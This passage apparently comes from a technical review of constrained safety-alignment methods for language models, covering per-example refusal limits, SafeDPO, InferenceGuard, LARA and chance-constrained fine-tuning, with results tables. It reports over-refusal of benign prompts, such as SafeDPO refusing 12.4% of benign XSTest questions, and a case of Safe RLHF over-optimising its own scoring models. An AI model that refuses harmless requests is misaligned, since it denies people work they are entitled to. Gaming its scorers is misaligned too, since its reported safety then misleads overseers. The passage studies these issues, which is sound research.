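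"Severity" here means distance from the limit, not the harm an answer would do. If the probability of refusing falls equally short on a question about reading a partner's messages and on one about poisoning a water supply, the refusal constraint penalizes both shortfalls equally. A cost model that grades harm could distinguish the two, but the constraint does not use one.

### Results in the safety task

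Hounie and colleagues drew 4,200 unsafe examples from each of three BeaverTails categories (violence, financial and property crime, and violations of privacy) and held out 600 of the total for testing. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca. They compared a fixed penalty (weight 5), an average limit, separate limits and relaxed separate limits, with SafeDPO as an outside baseline.

Separate limits gave the lowest constraint loss on the worst 5% of test examples, averaging 0.09, compared with 0.31 for the average limit and 0.32 for the fixed penalty. The objective, which measures drift from the reference model on ordinary instructions, was also lowest with separate limits, at 0.19, compared with 0.38 for the average limit and 1.9 for the fixed penalty.

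Separate limits also led to less drift, which is odd because any model that meets a limit on every example also meets it on average. The best model under the average limit should therefore drift no further than the best model under separate limits. Hounie and colleagues attribute the result to a single multiplier penalising some inputs too heavily. That explanation can't hold for exact solutions at the same limit, so imperfect training or a difference in limits must be responsible. Training with the average limit was erratic. The limit of −0.24 produced a drift of 5 in one set of results and 0.17 in another, close to the 0.15 for separate limits.

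The table adds the relaxed runs and SafeDPO to the results given earlier. The measures are the same as before.

| Training | Win rate | Harmful prompts refused | Responses judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each prompt | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed, β = 10 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 2 | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.6% |
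| SafeDPO, Δ = 5 | 32.3% | 48.2% | 32.6% |
| SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | 15.7% | 74.7% | 78.6% |

Relaxation recovered almost all of the lost helpfulness but eliminated most of the refusals. At β = 20, the model no longer refused a quarter of the harmful prompts, and its win rate rose by 1.8 points. This is consistent with a squared penalty, which loosens the limit on nearly every unsafe prompt instead of only on outliers.

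Hounie and colleagues claim that relaxed limits beat average limits on helpfulness and safety at higher refusal rates, but the evidence is mixed. The relaxed model at β = 20 had a slightly higher win rate and refusal rate than the model with an average limit of −0.28. But only 76.6% of its responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were harmless, compared with 88.0% under the average limit. At lower levels of safety, the model with an average limit of −0.32 was as helpful as the relaxed model at β = 5 and refused nearly twice as many harmful prompts. Hounie and colleagues acknowledge that average limits are competitive in this range, but they doubt that models this unsafe have any practical use.

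SafeDPO lost far more helpfulness than any other method in the table, and a larger margin didn't make it consistently safer. This is weak evidence against fixed margins in general, because SafeDPO learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked for helpfulness and labeled for safety, whereas Hounie and colleagues built their data for refusals and varied only the margin.

In another experiment, Hounie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, to decide whether to call a software tool, ask the user for missing information or admit that it can't help. They scored each type of decision with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. With average limits, the model scored 87.1 on admitting that it can't help but only 60.2 on asking for information. With a limit on each example, it scored 79.1 and 77.2. The limits on individual examples made the scores more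 even across types of decision, although no type had its own limit. On a second model of similar size, the weaker score rose by about five points and the stronger score hardly changed.

### What a multiplier means for an unseen prompt

The multipliers are used only during training, so a user's prompt has no λ. Training with a large λ on one difficult example changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, and the effect may or may not carry over to similar prompts. It carried over to held-out prompts from the three BeaverTails categories, but hardly at all on the PKU-SafeRLHF data that Hounie and colleagues tried first. Their theory covers the training examples and does not establish how closely the result matches the solution for all prompts.

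A fully converged multiplier would still be informative about its example, because it measures how much the objective would improve if that example's limit were looser. A large value could mean that the prompt is hard, unlike the rest of the data, or mislabeled. If annotators had marked a harmless question as unsafe, its multiplier would keep rising for as long as the model kept answering. The unanimous labels in the safety data made such errors less likely, but about ten updates per example would probably have been too few for the multipliers to converge.

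A category's multiplier is based on many prompts, so it is a better guide to a new prompt of the same kind than a single example's multiplier. But it reflects only the category's average. In the two-prompt category described earlier, the same multiplier of 0.33 applies to the prompt that the model answers 21% of the time and to the one it answers 99% of the time.

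## Ruling out every unsafe response

Separate multipliers discourage unsafe responses without forbidding them. Two methods instead start from the constraint that every response must be safe. SafeDPO builds this constraint into training, and InferenceGuard applies it while a model generates its answer.

### From a hard constraint to preference pairs

Kim and colleagues start with the problem that Dai and colleagues set aside. The best policy for this problem, described earlier, keeps only the reference model's safe responses. SafeDPO uses preference data to train a model towards this policy.

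The derivation replaces the reward R with a cost-augmented reward R_c, which equals R for safe responses and minus infinity for unsafe ones. This makes a separate safety constraint unnecessary, because any policy that can give an unsafe response has an expected reward of minus infinity.

To justify the infinite penalty, they subtract a finite penalty M from the reward of every unsafe response and let M grow. Besides the minimum probability δ of a safe response mentioned earlier, they assume that rewards lie between R_min and R_max. The best policy then gives unsafe responses to any prompt with probability at most ε once

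M ≥ R_max − R_min + β·ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β·ln((1 − ε)/ε).

In the running example, reducing harmful answers to 5% requires M = 4.94, the same as the chance constraint's multiplier. Reducing them to one in a million requires M = 15.8. If the reference model refused only once in a thousand, reducing harmful answers to 5% would require M = 11.9. The penalty has to be infinite only if the probability of a harmful answer must be exactly zero.

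The next step replaces the reward with preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two safe responses compare as before. A safe response beats an unsafe one with probability 1, since the difference between their rewards is infinite. Each item in the dataset has two responses, a label for the more helpful one, and a safe or unsafe label for each. SafeDPO rearranges the pairs as follows:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
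- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, so the safe response becomes the preferred one.
- If both responses are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

The last step is ordinary DPO on the rearranged pairs. The method needs no reward model, cost model or harmlessness ranking. Kim and colleagues prove that its loss equals the loss they would get from preferences based on R_c.

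The third rule is more a convention than a deduction, because the difference between two infinite penalties is undefined. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs of unsafe responses never arise in the ideal data, since unsafe responses have zero probability there. In practice, a prompt whose two recorded responses are both unsafe contributes nothing to training, although the model may most need correcting on such prompts.

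### Why the margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged

Swapping pairs may suppress unsafe responses only gradually, so Kim and colleagues add the fixed margin Δ described earlier. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss becomes −ln σ(G − Δ), where G is the gap in favour of the safe response.

Every Δ ≥ 0 provably gives the same best policies. For any Δ, the loss keeps falling as G grows, and it approaches zero only as the probability of the unsafe response goes to zero. Pairs of two safe responses have no margin, so Δ doesn't change their ranking by helpfulness.

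The proof applies to a policy that can assign any probability to a response, including zero. A neural network can't do this, and it uses the same parameters to separate safe from unsafe responses and to rank the safe ones. A larger Δ puts more weight on separating safe from unsafe responses. The proof doesn't contradict the objection in *BSO* that the margin is a heuristic.

The main experiments used β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. G is β times a difference in log-probabilities, so it reaches 10 only when the odds of the unsafe response against the safe one have fallen by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Training therefore pushes the two responses apart at close to full strength for as long as it runs. Even without a margin (Δ = 0), the push fades only around G = 3, where the odds have already fallen by a factor of e³⁰. This may explain why SafeDPO already suppressed most unsafe responses at Δ = 0.

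Kim and colleagues warn against making Δ very large, because the update then keeps lowering the probability of unsafe text at a constant rate, which can damage the model's language in general. Setting Δ to 50 made the model less helpful, and they recommend values up to 10.

### Results on safety prompts

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, an earlier release with about 27,000 training pairs, to make the reference model. From this model they trained SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and three versions of DPO. For SACPO, they tested the released model. One DPO version learned from helpfulness rankings, another from harmlessness rankings, and the third from helpfulness rankings after they had removed every pair whose preferred response was unsafe.

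The unified cost model and GPT-4 judged one response to each of about 800 test prompts. A reward model measured helpfulness, with scores scaled so that the reference model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness gets 10.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% |
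| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100.0% |

Removing pairs with unsafe winners barely improved safety, and adding a margin of 10 to that version raised its safety rate only to 62%. The pairs that SafeDPO swaps are therefore important, because they train the model to prefer a safe response over an attractive unsafe one.

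Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding a margin to other versions of DPO can't make them match SafeDPO. In their experiments, though, DPO trained on harmlessness rankings with a margin of 10 came close on safety, with a safety rate of 93.9% compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. Harmlessness rankings usually put the safe response first already, so the two methods treat pairs with one safe and one unsafe response in much the same way. SafeDPO was more helpful, scoring 4.9 against 3.4, probably because it ranks safe responses by helpfulness.

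Another set of results shows safety compensation directly. Kim and colleagues scored the models with a cost model very similar to the one used to train Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF had a lower average cost than SafeDPO (−11.8 versus −7.7), but more of its responses were unsafe (8.8% versus 4.0%). Kim and colleagues present the results as evidence that Safe RLHF had over-optimised its own scoring models, which could also explain part of the difference in average cost.

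The gap between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF was smaller in human evaluation. Five annotators labeled two responses from each model to 100 questions. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, and found about half of each model's responses helpful. The reference model's responses were safe 43% of the time and helpful 87% of the time. Annotators had instructions to label a refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful, so a safer model was bound to score lower on helpfulness on these questions.

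SafeDPO's clearest advantage is that it trains faster and uses less memory. Training took 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took almost ten hours, including training its reward and cost models. SafeDPO also keeps only two networks in memory during training, compared with six for Safe RLHF.

### Refusing harmless questions

XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 benign ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 classified every SafeDPO response to the unsafe prompts as harmless, but it classified 12.4% of SafeDPO's responses to the benign prompts as full or partial refusals. Safe RLHF responded harmlessly to 84.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 3.2% of the benign ones. Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers and refused 23 more benign prompts.

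Kim and colleagues acknowledge extra refusals as a structural trade-off of the hard constraint, which they say may make a model conservative when a benign prompt looks like a harmful one. But the ideal policy under that constraint removes only unsafe responses, so on a prompt whose responses are all safe it behaves as if there were no constraint. The extra refusals more likely come from generalisation. SafeDPO's training pairs repeatedly favour cautious answers to questions about violence or crime, and few would train the model to give direct answers to harmless questions that sound similar.

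### Why the probability never reaches zero

The cost model still scored 25 of SafeDPO's 798 test responses as unsafe. On nine of those prompts, Safe RLHF's response was safe.

The dataset contains only two responses to each prompt, while the theory covers every possible response. This is a more serious limitation than the one shown in the analysis of RePO, that a network's output probabilities are never exactly zero, because a response with a probability of one in a trillion would not appear in a test of 798 prompts.

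Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt half the time and otherwise gives one of two differently worded harmful answers, each with probability 1/4. The dataset pairs the refusal with only one of these answers. A policy that eliminated that answer and kept the ratio between the other two responses would still answer harmfully a third of the time. A trained network does better because suppressing one harmful answer also suppresses similar ones. SafeDPO's safety rate depends on this generalisation, which the proofs don't cover.

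The loss also depends only on how likely the two responses are relative to each other. Training can widen this gap by making both less likely, as long as the unsafe one falls faster. The lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset, and the loss doesn't determine whether those are safe.

Training for longer is not a simple remedy, because the model can overfit. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report severe overfitting in safety training with DPO, which they trace to the model comprehending one response in a pair better than the other. Their method adjusts how strongly training acts on each response. *Suan* (2026) describes another DPO variant, which limits overfitting by stopping the gap between preferred and rejected responses from growing without bound. This conflicts with SafeDPO, whose ideal solution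 requires that gap to be infinite on every mixed pair.

Even a perfectly trained model would only exclude responses that the labels mark as unsafe. Annotators sometimes disagree about these labels, and a wrong label can make SafeDPO swap the order of a pair it should have left alone.

### Tracking a safety budget during generation

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which controls how a model generates text without changing its parameters. It searches through possible continuations of a response and rejects those that exceed a safety budget. (This is a different group from the one that built PKU-SafeRLHF.)

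They describe generation as a constrained decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A cost model assigns a safety cost to each partial response. The usual constraint would limit the expected total cost. InferenceGuard instead limits the total for each response, and to do so it adds a number to the state, the remaining budget z:

z₀ = d and z_{t+1} = (z_t − C_t)/γ,

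where d is the initial budget, C_t is the safety cost at step t, and γ is a discount factor, which the experiments set to 0.999. Ignoring γ, a response with a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4 and 2 has 1 left. Another cost of 2 would exceed the budget.

With z in the state, the constraint becomes part of the objective. A response gets its ordinary reward while z is above zero and an infinite penalty otherwise. The search uses a large finite penalty instead.

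Scoring partial responses is difficult because a harmless opening can lead to a harmful ending. Ji and colleagues therefore train a critic to predict whether the finished response will stay within budget and how much reward it will earn. The critic takes as input the remaining budget and the language model's internal activations, which they call the latent space. Using the activations keeps the critic to 0.7 billion parameters, much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model it guides. They prove that the best policy defined on the activations is also the best on the text, assuming the activations exactly determine the costs and the next state.

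The search then proceeds in blocks of 32 tokens:

1. The language model samples 128 possible continuations.
2. The critic scores them. Any continuation that it predicts will exceed the budget receives the large penalty.
3. If none appears safe, the model samples again, without reusing the tokens that it placed at the same positions in the failed attempts.
4. The search keeps the 32 best continuations and extends them, up to 128 tokens in total.

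Another version omits the critic and checks the cost of each partial response directly.

### What "almost surely" assumes

In probability theory, an event happens almost surely if its probability is one. A language model's possible responses can be listed one by one, so a policy that is almost surely safe gives every unsafe response a probability of zero. Almost sure safety is therefore the same as the every-response constraint with limit d.

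If a response over budget had positive probability, its infinite penalty would make the policy's expected cost infinite. A policy with a finite expected cost therefore never exceeds the budget. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, so it doesn't apply to prompts for which every response exceeds the budget.

It also describes the best possible policy, whereas InferenceGuard samples a limited number of candidates. If each sampled continuation has a 5% chance of being safe, 128 independent samples will almost always include a safe one. If the chance is only 1%, all 128 will be unsafe 28% of the time. A second round helps, but the method still depends on how often the original model produces a safe response.

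The derivation also assumes that safety costs are never negative, so the budget can only shrink. Ji and colleagues consider this natural because violations incur penalties. Yet their experiments use the cost model from Safe RLHF and report negative average costs. If negative costs enter the budget, harmless text early in a response can make room for harmful text later, which brings back safety compensation within a single response.

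### Safety, reward and time

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B and with Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. They compared it with other search methods that score candidates by reward minus a fixed multiple of cost. Both versions of beam search in the table extend 128 candidates in blocks without retrying failed attempts. One uses the fixed multiplier λ = 5, and the other uses the safety budget.

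| Starting model | Method | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, λ = 5 | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% | 32 |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, budget | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% | 39 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard, no critic | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.1% | 65 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard, critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |
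| Beaver-7B-v3 | None | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Beam search, λ = 5 | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% | 64 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Beam search, budget | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard, no critic | 10.26 | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard, critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100.0% | 39 |

On Alpaca-7B, beam search with a fixed multiplier and InferenceGuard with the critic had almost the same average cost, at −1.02 and −1.01. But only half of the beam search responses stayed within budget, compared with 91% for InferenceGuard. Ji and colleagues observe that the fixed multiplier makes already safe answers safer, which lowers reward without removing violations.

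Most of InferenceGuard's gain on Alpaca-7B seems to come from retrying. Replacing the multiplier with a budget raised the share of responses within budget by nine points. InferenceGuard without its critic, which mainly adds a second attempt with blocked tokens, raised it by another 29, and the critic added three more. Blocking tokens may harm the writing, as some of the published Alpaca-7B examples are ungrammatical refusals.

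These safety rates aren't comparable with SafeDPO's, because a response counts as safe here if its total cost is at most 10, not zero, and the same cost model both guides the search and scores the result. The 100% safety rate on Beaver-7B-v3 therefore shows that the search can find responses that its own cost model rates as safe when it starts from a model that is already fairly safe. On Alpaca-7B, 9% of responses exceeded the budget despite the theorem.

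The search also takes about 65 times as long as ordinary generation on Alpaca-7B and about 32 times as long on Beaver-7B-v3. Users face this delay with every response, whereas SafeDPO requires extra computation only during training.

### Keeping an average constraint at decoding time

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) presents LARA, which also controls generation but keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost. LARA estimates one multiplier λ in advance, then scores candidates from the frozen model by R − λC.

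To find λ, LARA samples several responses from the reference model to each prompt in a small calibration set and scores them. It then minimises

g(λ) = β·E_x[ln E_y[exp((R(x,y) − λC(x,y))/β)]] + λτ,

where y comes from the reference model and τ is the limit on average cost. The slope of g equals τ minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ, so minimising g amounts to the binary search described earlier. The same samples serve for every λ, so the search needs no further generation.

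The estimate's error is guaranteed to shrink as the numbers of prompts and samples grow, but the constants in the bound are impractically large. With the rewards and costs of the running example and a search range for λ up to 1, reducing one of the bound's error terms to one unit of cost would require more than 10²⁸ samples per prompt. The actual error is probably far smaller than the bound.

LARA works most directly with Best-of-N, which samples N complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. λ is only approximate for this method, because its formula assumes a policy that reweights responses smoothly, whereas Best-of-N always takes the top candidate. The paper, however, describes λ as exact for Best-of-N and as a heuristic for methods that steer generation token by token. In the running example, with the earlier limit of −5.02 and λ = 0.494, Best-of-8 has an average cost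 of −4.98, slightly above the limit.

The difference between an average constraint and a constraint on each response is clearer when the limit is zero. LARA sets λ to 0 because the average cost already meets this limit, so Best-of-8 chooses by reward alone and answers each prompt, including the harmful one, 99.6% of the time. A rule that discards candidates with costs above zero and picks the highest-reward candidate left would answer the benign prompt just as often. It would answer the harmful prompt only when all eight candidates were harmful, which happens 0.4% of the time.

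The experiments used two 3-billion-parameter models and a BeaverTails test set. As λ rose, the average cost under Best-of-N fell below the limit near the calibrated value, which was 0.6 for the Llama model. Raising λ further lowered the cost but made responses less helpful. On 1,024 prompts, Best-of-N with the calibrated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to the unified reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, reversing the ranking that Kim and colleagues found with a larger model.

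GPT-4o-mini's ratings of Best-of-N hardly changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. A judge that rates safe answers as more helpful can't measure the trade-off between helpfulness and safety very well. The same problem may have favoured SafeDPO in the GPT-4 evaluations by Kim and colleagues, who raise it in their paper.

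### When no response is both safe and helpful

For some prompts, the only safe response is a refusal. SafeDPO's ideal policy always refuses these prompts, no matter how valuable another response would be or how slightly it would violate the constraint. The policy excludes a medical answer with a cost of +0.1 just as it excludes bomb-making instructions with a cost of +10. InferenceGuard allows some harm within its budget, but it returns a refusal only if its search finds one. LARA can give the medical answer if the answer's reward is high enough, because lower costs on other prompts make up for its cost.

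The methods differ more when no safe response is available. SafeDPO's formula is then undefined. With a finite penalty M, every response to the prompt receives the same deduction, which cancels out, so the best policy again favours the most rewarding response. Kim and colleagues consider this case unlikely because a refusal can always count as safe, but their bound still requires the reference model to refuse with reasonable probability. A penalty on the size of the violation, like RePO's, would at least favour the less harmful responses.

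InferenceGuard has no built-in refusal for when every candidate in the last round fails the safety check. The search keeps them anyway and continues. They all have the same penalty, so their scores can't identify the least harmful one. With λ above zero, LARA does account for the degree of harm and picks the candidate with the best balance of reward and cost, but that candidate can still be unsafe.

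## Chance constraints on how often safety fails

SafeDPO and InferenceGuard aim to remove every unsafe response, but neither fully succeeds in practice. A chance constraint instead limits how often the model may fail. Operations researchers introduced the idea in the late 1950s for decisions that depend on uncertain data. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe it as a compromise for cases where enforcing a constraint every time would be too costly or impossible. In a standard example, an investor maximises the expected return while keeping the probability of losing money at or below 5%. In a ten-asset version from Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization*, this condition lowers the expected return from 10.66% to 7.51% and the probability of a loss from 20.3% to 5%. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that checking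 a chance constraint by simulation takes too much computation when the tolerated probability is very small. They also note that the set of acceptable decisions is often not convex, which makes the best one hard to find.

### Three different probabilities

For the investor, the only source of randomness is the market. A language model has at least three sources, and papers base safety guarantees on each of them:

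- Over prompts: the share of prompts on which the model fails.
- Over responses: the probability that the model gives an unsafe response to one particular prompt.
- Over data: the probability that unrepresentative data leads a developer to accept a model that breaks its limit.

A 5% failure probability over data means that one in twenty runs of the whole training procedure may produce a model that breaks its limit, and the violation can be any size.

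Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of examples in a fixed dataset on which safety fails. The dataset pairs each prompt with one approved response, so the limit does not depend on responses sampled from the model.

Hounie and colleagues set a minimum probability of refusing each unsafe prompt, so their constraints concern the model's responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), defines this kind of probability more generally, as the probability that a classifier or a person will judge the model's response to a fixed prompt harmful. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues want to bound this probability, and they object that earlier estimates of rare harmful behaviour covered only the randomness in the choice of prompt. Their method measures a finished model and does not train one to meet a limit.

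Guarantees based on data come with a confidence level, usually written 1 − δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives such a guarantee for a model's average cost. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper bound on the risk of harmful output that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

A guarantee can also combine two probabilities. *SAFER* (2025), which concerns correct answers rather than harm, describes a method that samples several answers to a question and aims to include at least one acceptable answer with high probability. A second probability accounts for randomness in the data used to tune the method. A safety claim of the same form would be that the model is safe on at least 95% of prompts, with 95% confidence.

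| Method | Source of randomness | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Prompts in a fixed dataset | Share of prompts whose approved response becomes much less likely |
| Hounie and colleagues | Responses to each prompt | Probability of refusing, from below on unsafe prompts |
| SafeDPO | Responses to each prompt | Probability of an unsafe response, in theory zero |
| InferenceGuard | Responses to each prompt | Probability of exceeding a safety budget, in theory zero |
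| Chittepu and colleagues | Training and test data | Probability of returning a model whose average cost is too high |
| *C-SafeGen* | Data used to compute the bound | Probability that the true risk exceeds the stated bound |

Safe RLHF, RePO and CS-RLHF control none of the three probabilities directly, because they constrain or penalise averages.

### Limiting how many examples get worse

Fine-tuning a safe model on a new task can weaken its safety, even if the new data is harmless. For each safety example, with prompt x and approved response y_s, Entesari and Fazlyab define the degradation as

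D = ln π_ref(y_s|x) − ln π(y_s|x).

A degradation of 2 means that the approved response has become e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than under the reference model. A negative value means that it has become more likely. The chance constraint is

(share of safety examples with D > τ) ≤ α,

where τ is the largest acceptable degradation and α is the tolerated fraction of failures.

Their proposition, described earlier, shows that a limit on average degradation does not provide this control. Suppose one model has a degradation of 2 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another has a degradation of 0.1 on every prompt. Both average 0.1, so both satisfy an average limit of 0.1. But under the first model, one approved response in twenty has become 7.4 times less likely, while under the second, every approved response has become about 10% less likely.

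With τ = 0.1, a chance constraint with α below 5% rejects the first model and accepts the second. At α = 5%, the value that Entesari and Fazlyab use, it accepts both. It would still accept the first model if the degradation on those prompts were 20 instead of 2. Hounie and colleagues raise this objection about severity.

### Replacing the count with a smooth bound

A count of failures gives training no useful gradient, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a function φ(D − τ) that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever D exceeds τ. The average of φ is then at least as large as the share of failures, so keeping the average at or below α also satisfies the chance constraint. They discuss two choices:

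- a ramp, φ(z) = max(1 + βz, 0)
- an exponential, φ(z) = exp(βz)

Here β sets the function's steepness and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that if the ramp's slope can vary, the ramp gives the tightest bound of any convex function of this kind. Optimising the slope leads to conditional value at risk, which the next section covers.

The exponential version has a link to finance. Taking logarithms turns the condition "average of exp(β(D − τ)) ≤ α" into

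(1/β)·ln E[exp(βD)] ≤ τ + (1/β)·ln α.

The left side is the entropic risk of D, an average that gives more weight to large values. It is close to the ordinary average when β is near zero and approaches the maximum of D as β grows. If the degradation D is 2 on 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest, its ordinary average is 0.1, while its entropic risk is 0.28 at β = 1 and 1.70 at β = 10.

The experiments use the ramp, with τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 5%. At these settings the exponential would reject even the reference model. Every D is zero there, and exp(−1) = 0.37 is well above 0.05. The ramp is zero at the same point, and it simplifies to 10·max(D, 0). The constraint that training actually enforces is therefore

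E[max(D, 0)] ≤ 0.005.

This is a limit on a rectified average, the same form as the penalty in RePO, with degradation in place of cost. It is much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. The model with a degradation of 2 on 5% of prompts just passes the chance constraint but exceeds this limit twentyfold. To pass, it could have a degradation of that size on at most 0.25% of prompts. A model with a degradation of 0.006 on every prompt also fails, although that is far below the threshold of 0.1. But the ramp grows with the size of each failure, which largely resolves the objection about severity.

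Convex bounds are often too strict. In another example from Stanford, a solution had to satisfy ten random constraints at once at least 90% of the time. The ramp bound produced a solution that did so 96% of the time on new samples, with an objective value of 3.60. Requiring each constraint to hold only on average gave a better objective value, 7.98, but that solution satisfied all ten constraints only 3% of the time.

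### Correcting the fine-tuning step

Safe RLHF enforces its limit by raising λ after violations have occurred. Entesari and Fazlyab instead adjust each training step so that it stays within the limit, using an idea from the control of robots and other physical systems. Let L be the ordinary fine-tuning loss and g the average of φ minus α, so the constraint is g ≤ 0. The ordinary step follows the direction −∇L. The method uses the closest direction d that satisfies

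∇g·d ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant. This problem has a closed-form solution:

d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = max((κg − ∇g·∇L)/‖∇g‖², 0).

If the ordinary step already satisfies the condition, λ is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise, the correction removes just enough of the step to satisfy the condition.

The experiments set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so the condition requires that the predicted value of g after the step not exceed zero. If g is −0.02 and the ordinary step would raise it by 0.03, the predicted value is +0.01, so the correction reduces the increase to 0.02. If g is already +0.02, the step has to lower it by at least 0.02.

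Entesari and Fazlyab say the correction favours examples near or above the threshold. With the ramp at their settings, though, every example whose approved response has become less likely gets the same weight, whether its degradation is 0.01 or 5. The correction therefore amounts to ordinary training on all the approved responses that have lost probability, whereas the exponential would concentrate the weight on those that have lost the most.

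Staying within the limit is guaranteed only if g and its gradient are known exactly. In practice, each step estimates them from ten safety examples, so a batch can easily miss a rare failure. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to the limit to allow for these estimation errors. Their experiments also use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so the actual steps may not satisfy the condition exactly.

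### Fine-tuning on data that is half harmful

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on three openly available models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 BeaverTails question-answer pairs labelled safe to produce a reference model. They then fine-tuned it for one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News) or solving grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Each task had 1,000 training examples, half of them harmful question-answer pairs. They compared the method with seven other defences and plain fine-tuning, using three random seeds for each.

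The harm score is the share of 700 harmful prompts on which the BeaverTails moderation classifier gave the response a harm probability above 0.4 in at least one category. On the sentiment task, the chance-constrained Qwen-3.5-4B had a harm score of 34.0%, compared with 54.6% after plain fine-tuning, and lost less than two points of accuracy. On the news task, the reduction in harm was similar, and accuracy was higher than with plain fine-tuning.

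Maths was the most demanding test, because the models still had much to learn. The table gives harm score and accuracy on 200 maths problems, both in percent, for four of the seven defences.

| Training | Qwen-4B harm | Qwen-4B accuracy | Qwen-9B harm | Qwen-9B accuracy | Llama-8B harm | Llama-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 18.5 |
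| Reference, after safety training | 35.0 | 17.0 | 54.6 | 25.0 | 78.6 | 17.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 89.4 | 35.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8 | 13.5 | 50.1 | 25.8 | 77.8 | 17.3 |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8 | 52.9 | 23.5 | 79.6 | 20.5 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2 | 61.3 | 31.7 | 82.4 | 35.8 |
| Booster | 71.5 | 42.7 | 61.9 | 59.7 | 90.8 | 34.2 |
| Chance constraint | 36.0 | 26.7 | 54.8 | 32.5 | 79.4 | 26.8 |

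The chance constraint kept harm close to the reference level on all three models. SafeLoRA and AsFT did too, with lower harm scores on Qwen-3.5-9B, but the models trained with them learned little or no maths. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that methods should be compared by how much of the task a model learns without exceeding the reference's harm. By that standard, their method did best on each model, though the margin is uncertain on Qwen-3.5-4B, where accuracy varied by 11 points either way between seeds.

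A limit on degradation relative to the reference model can at best preserve the safety that model already has, and here the reference often had little. The safety training raised the harm score of Qwen-3.5-9B from 43.4% to 54.6% and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 78.6%.

The method was robust to changes in the amount of harmful data. On the sentiment task, raising the harmful share from 5% to 50% increased the harm score of Qwen-3.5-4B from 31.1% to 34.0% with the method, and from 42.5% to 54.6% with plain fine-tuning. The trade-off looks less favourable on maths with only 5% harmful data, where the chance constraint gave a harm score of 38.6% and an accuracy of 39.5%, while SafeGrad gave 41.5% and 62.3%. Some developers would accept SafeGrad's slightly higher harm score for its much higher accuracy.

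In a further experiment on the sentiment task, raising α from 1% to 20% left the harm score between 30.0% and 32.0%, with no clear trend. Entesari and Fazlyab present this as robustness, but it also means α did not control the measured rate of harm. The constraint may rarely have affected training on this easy task.

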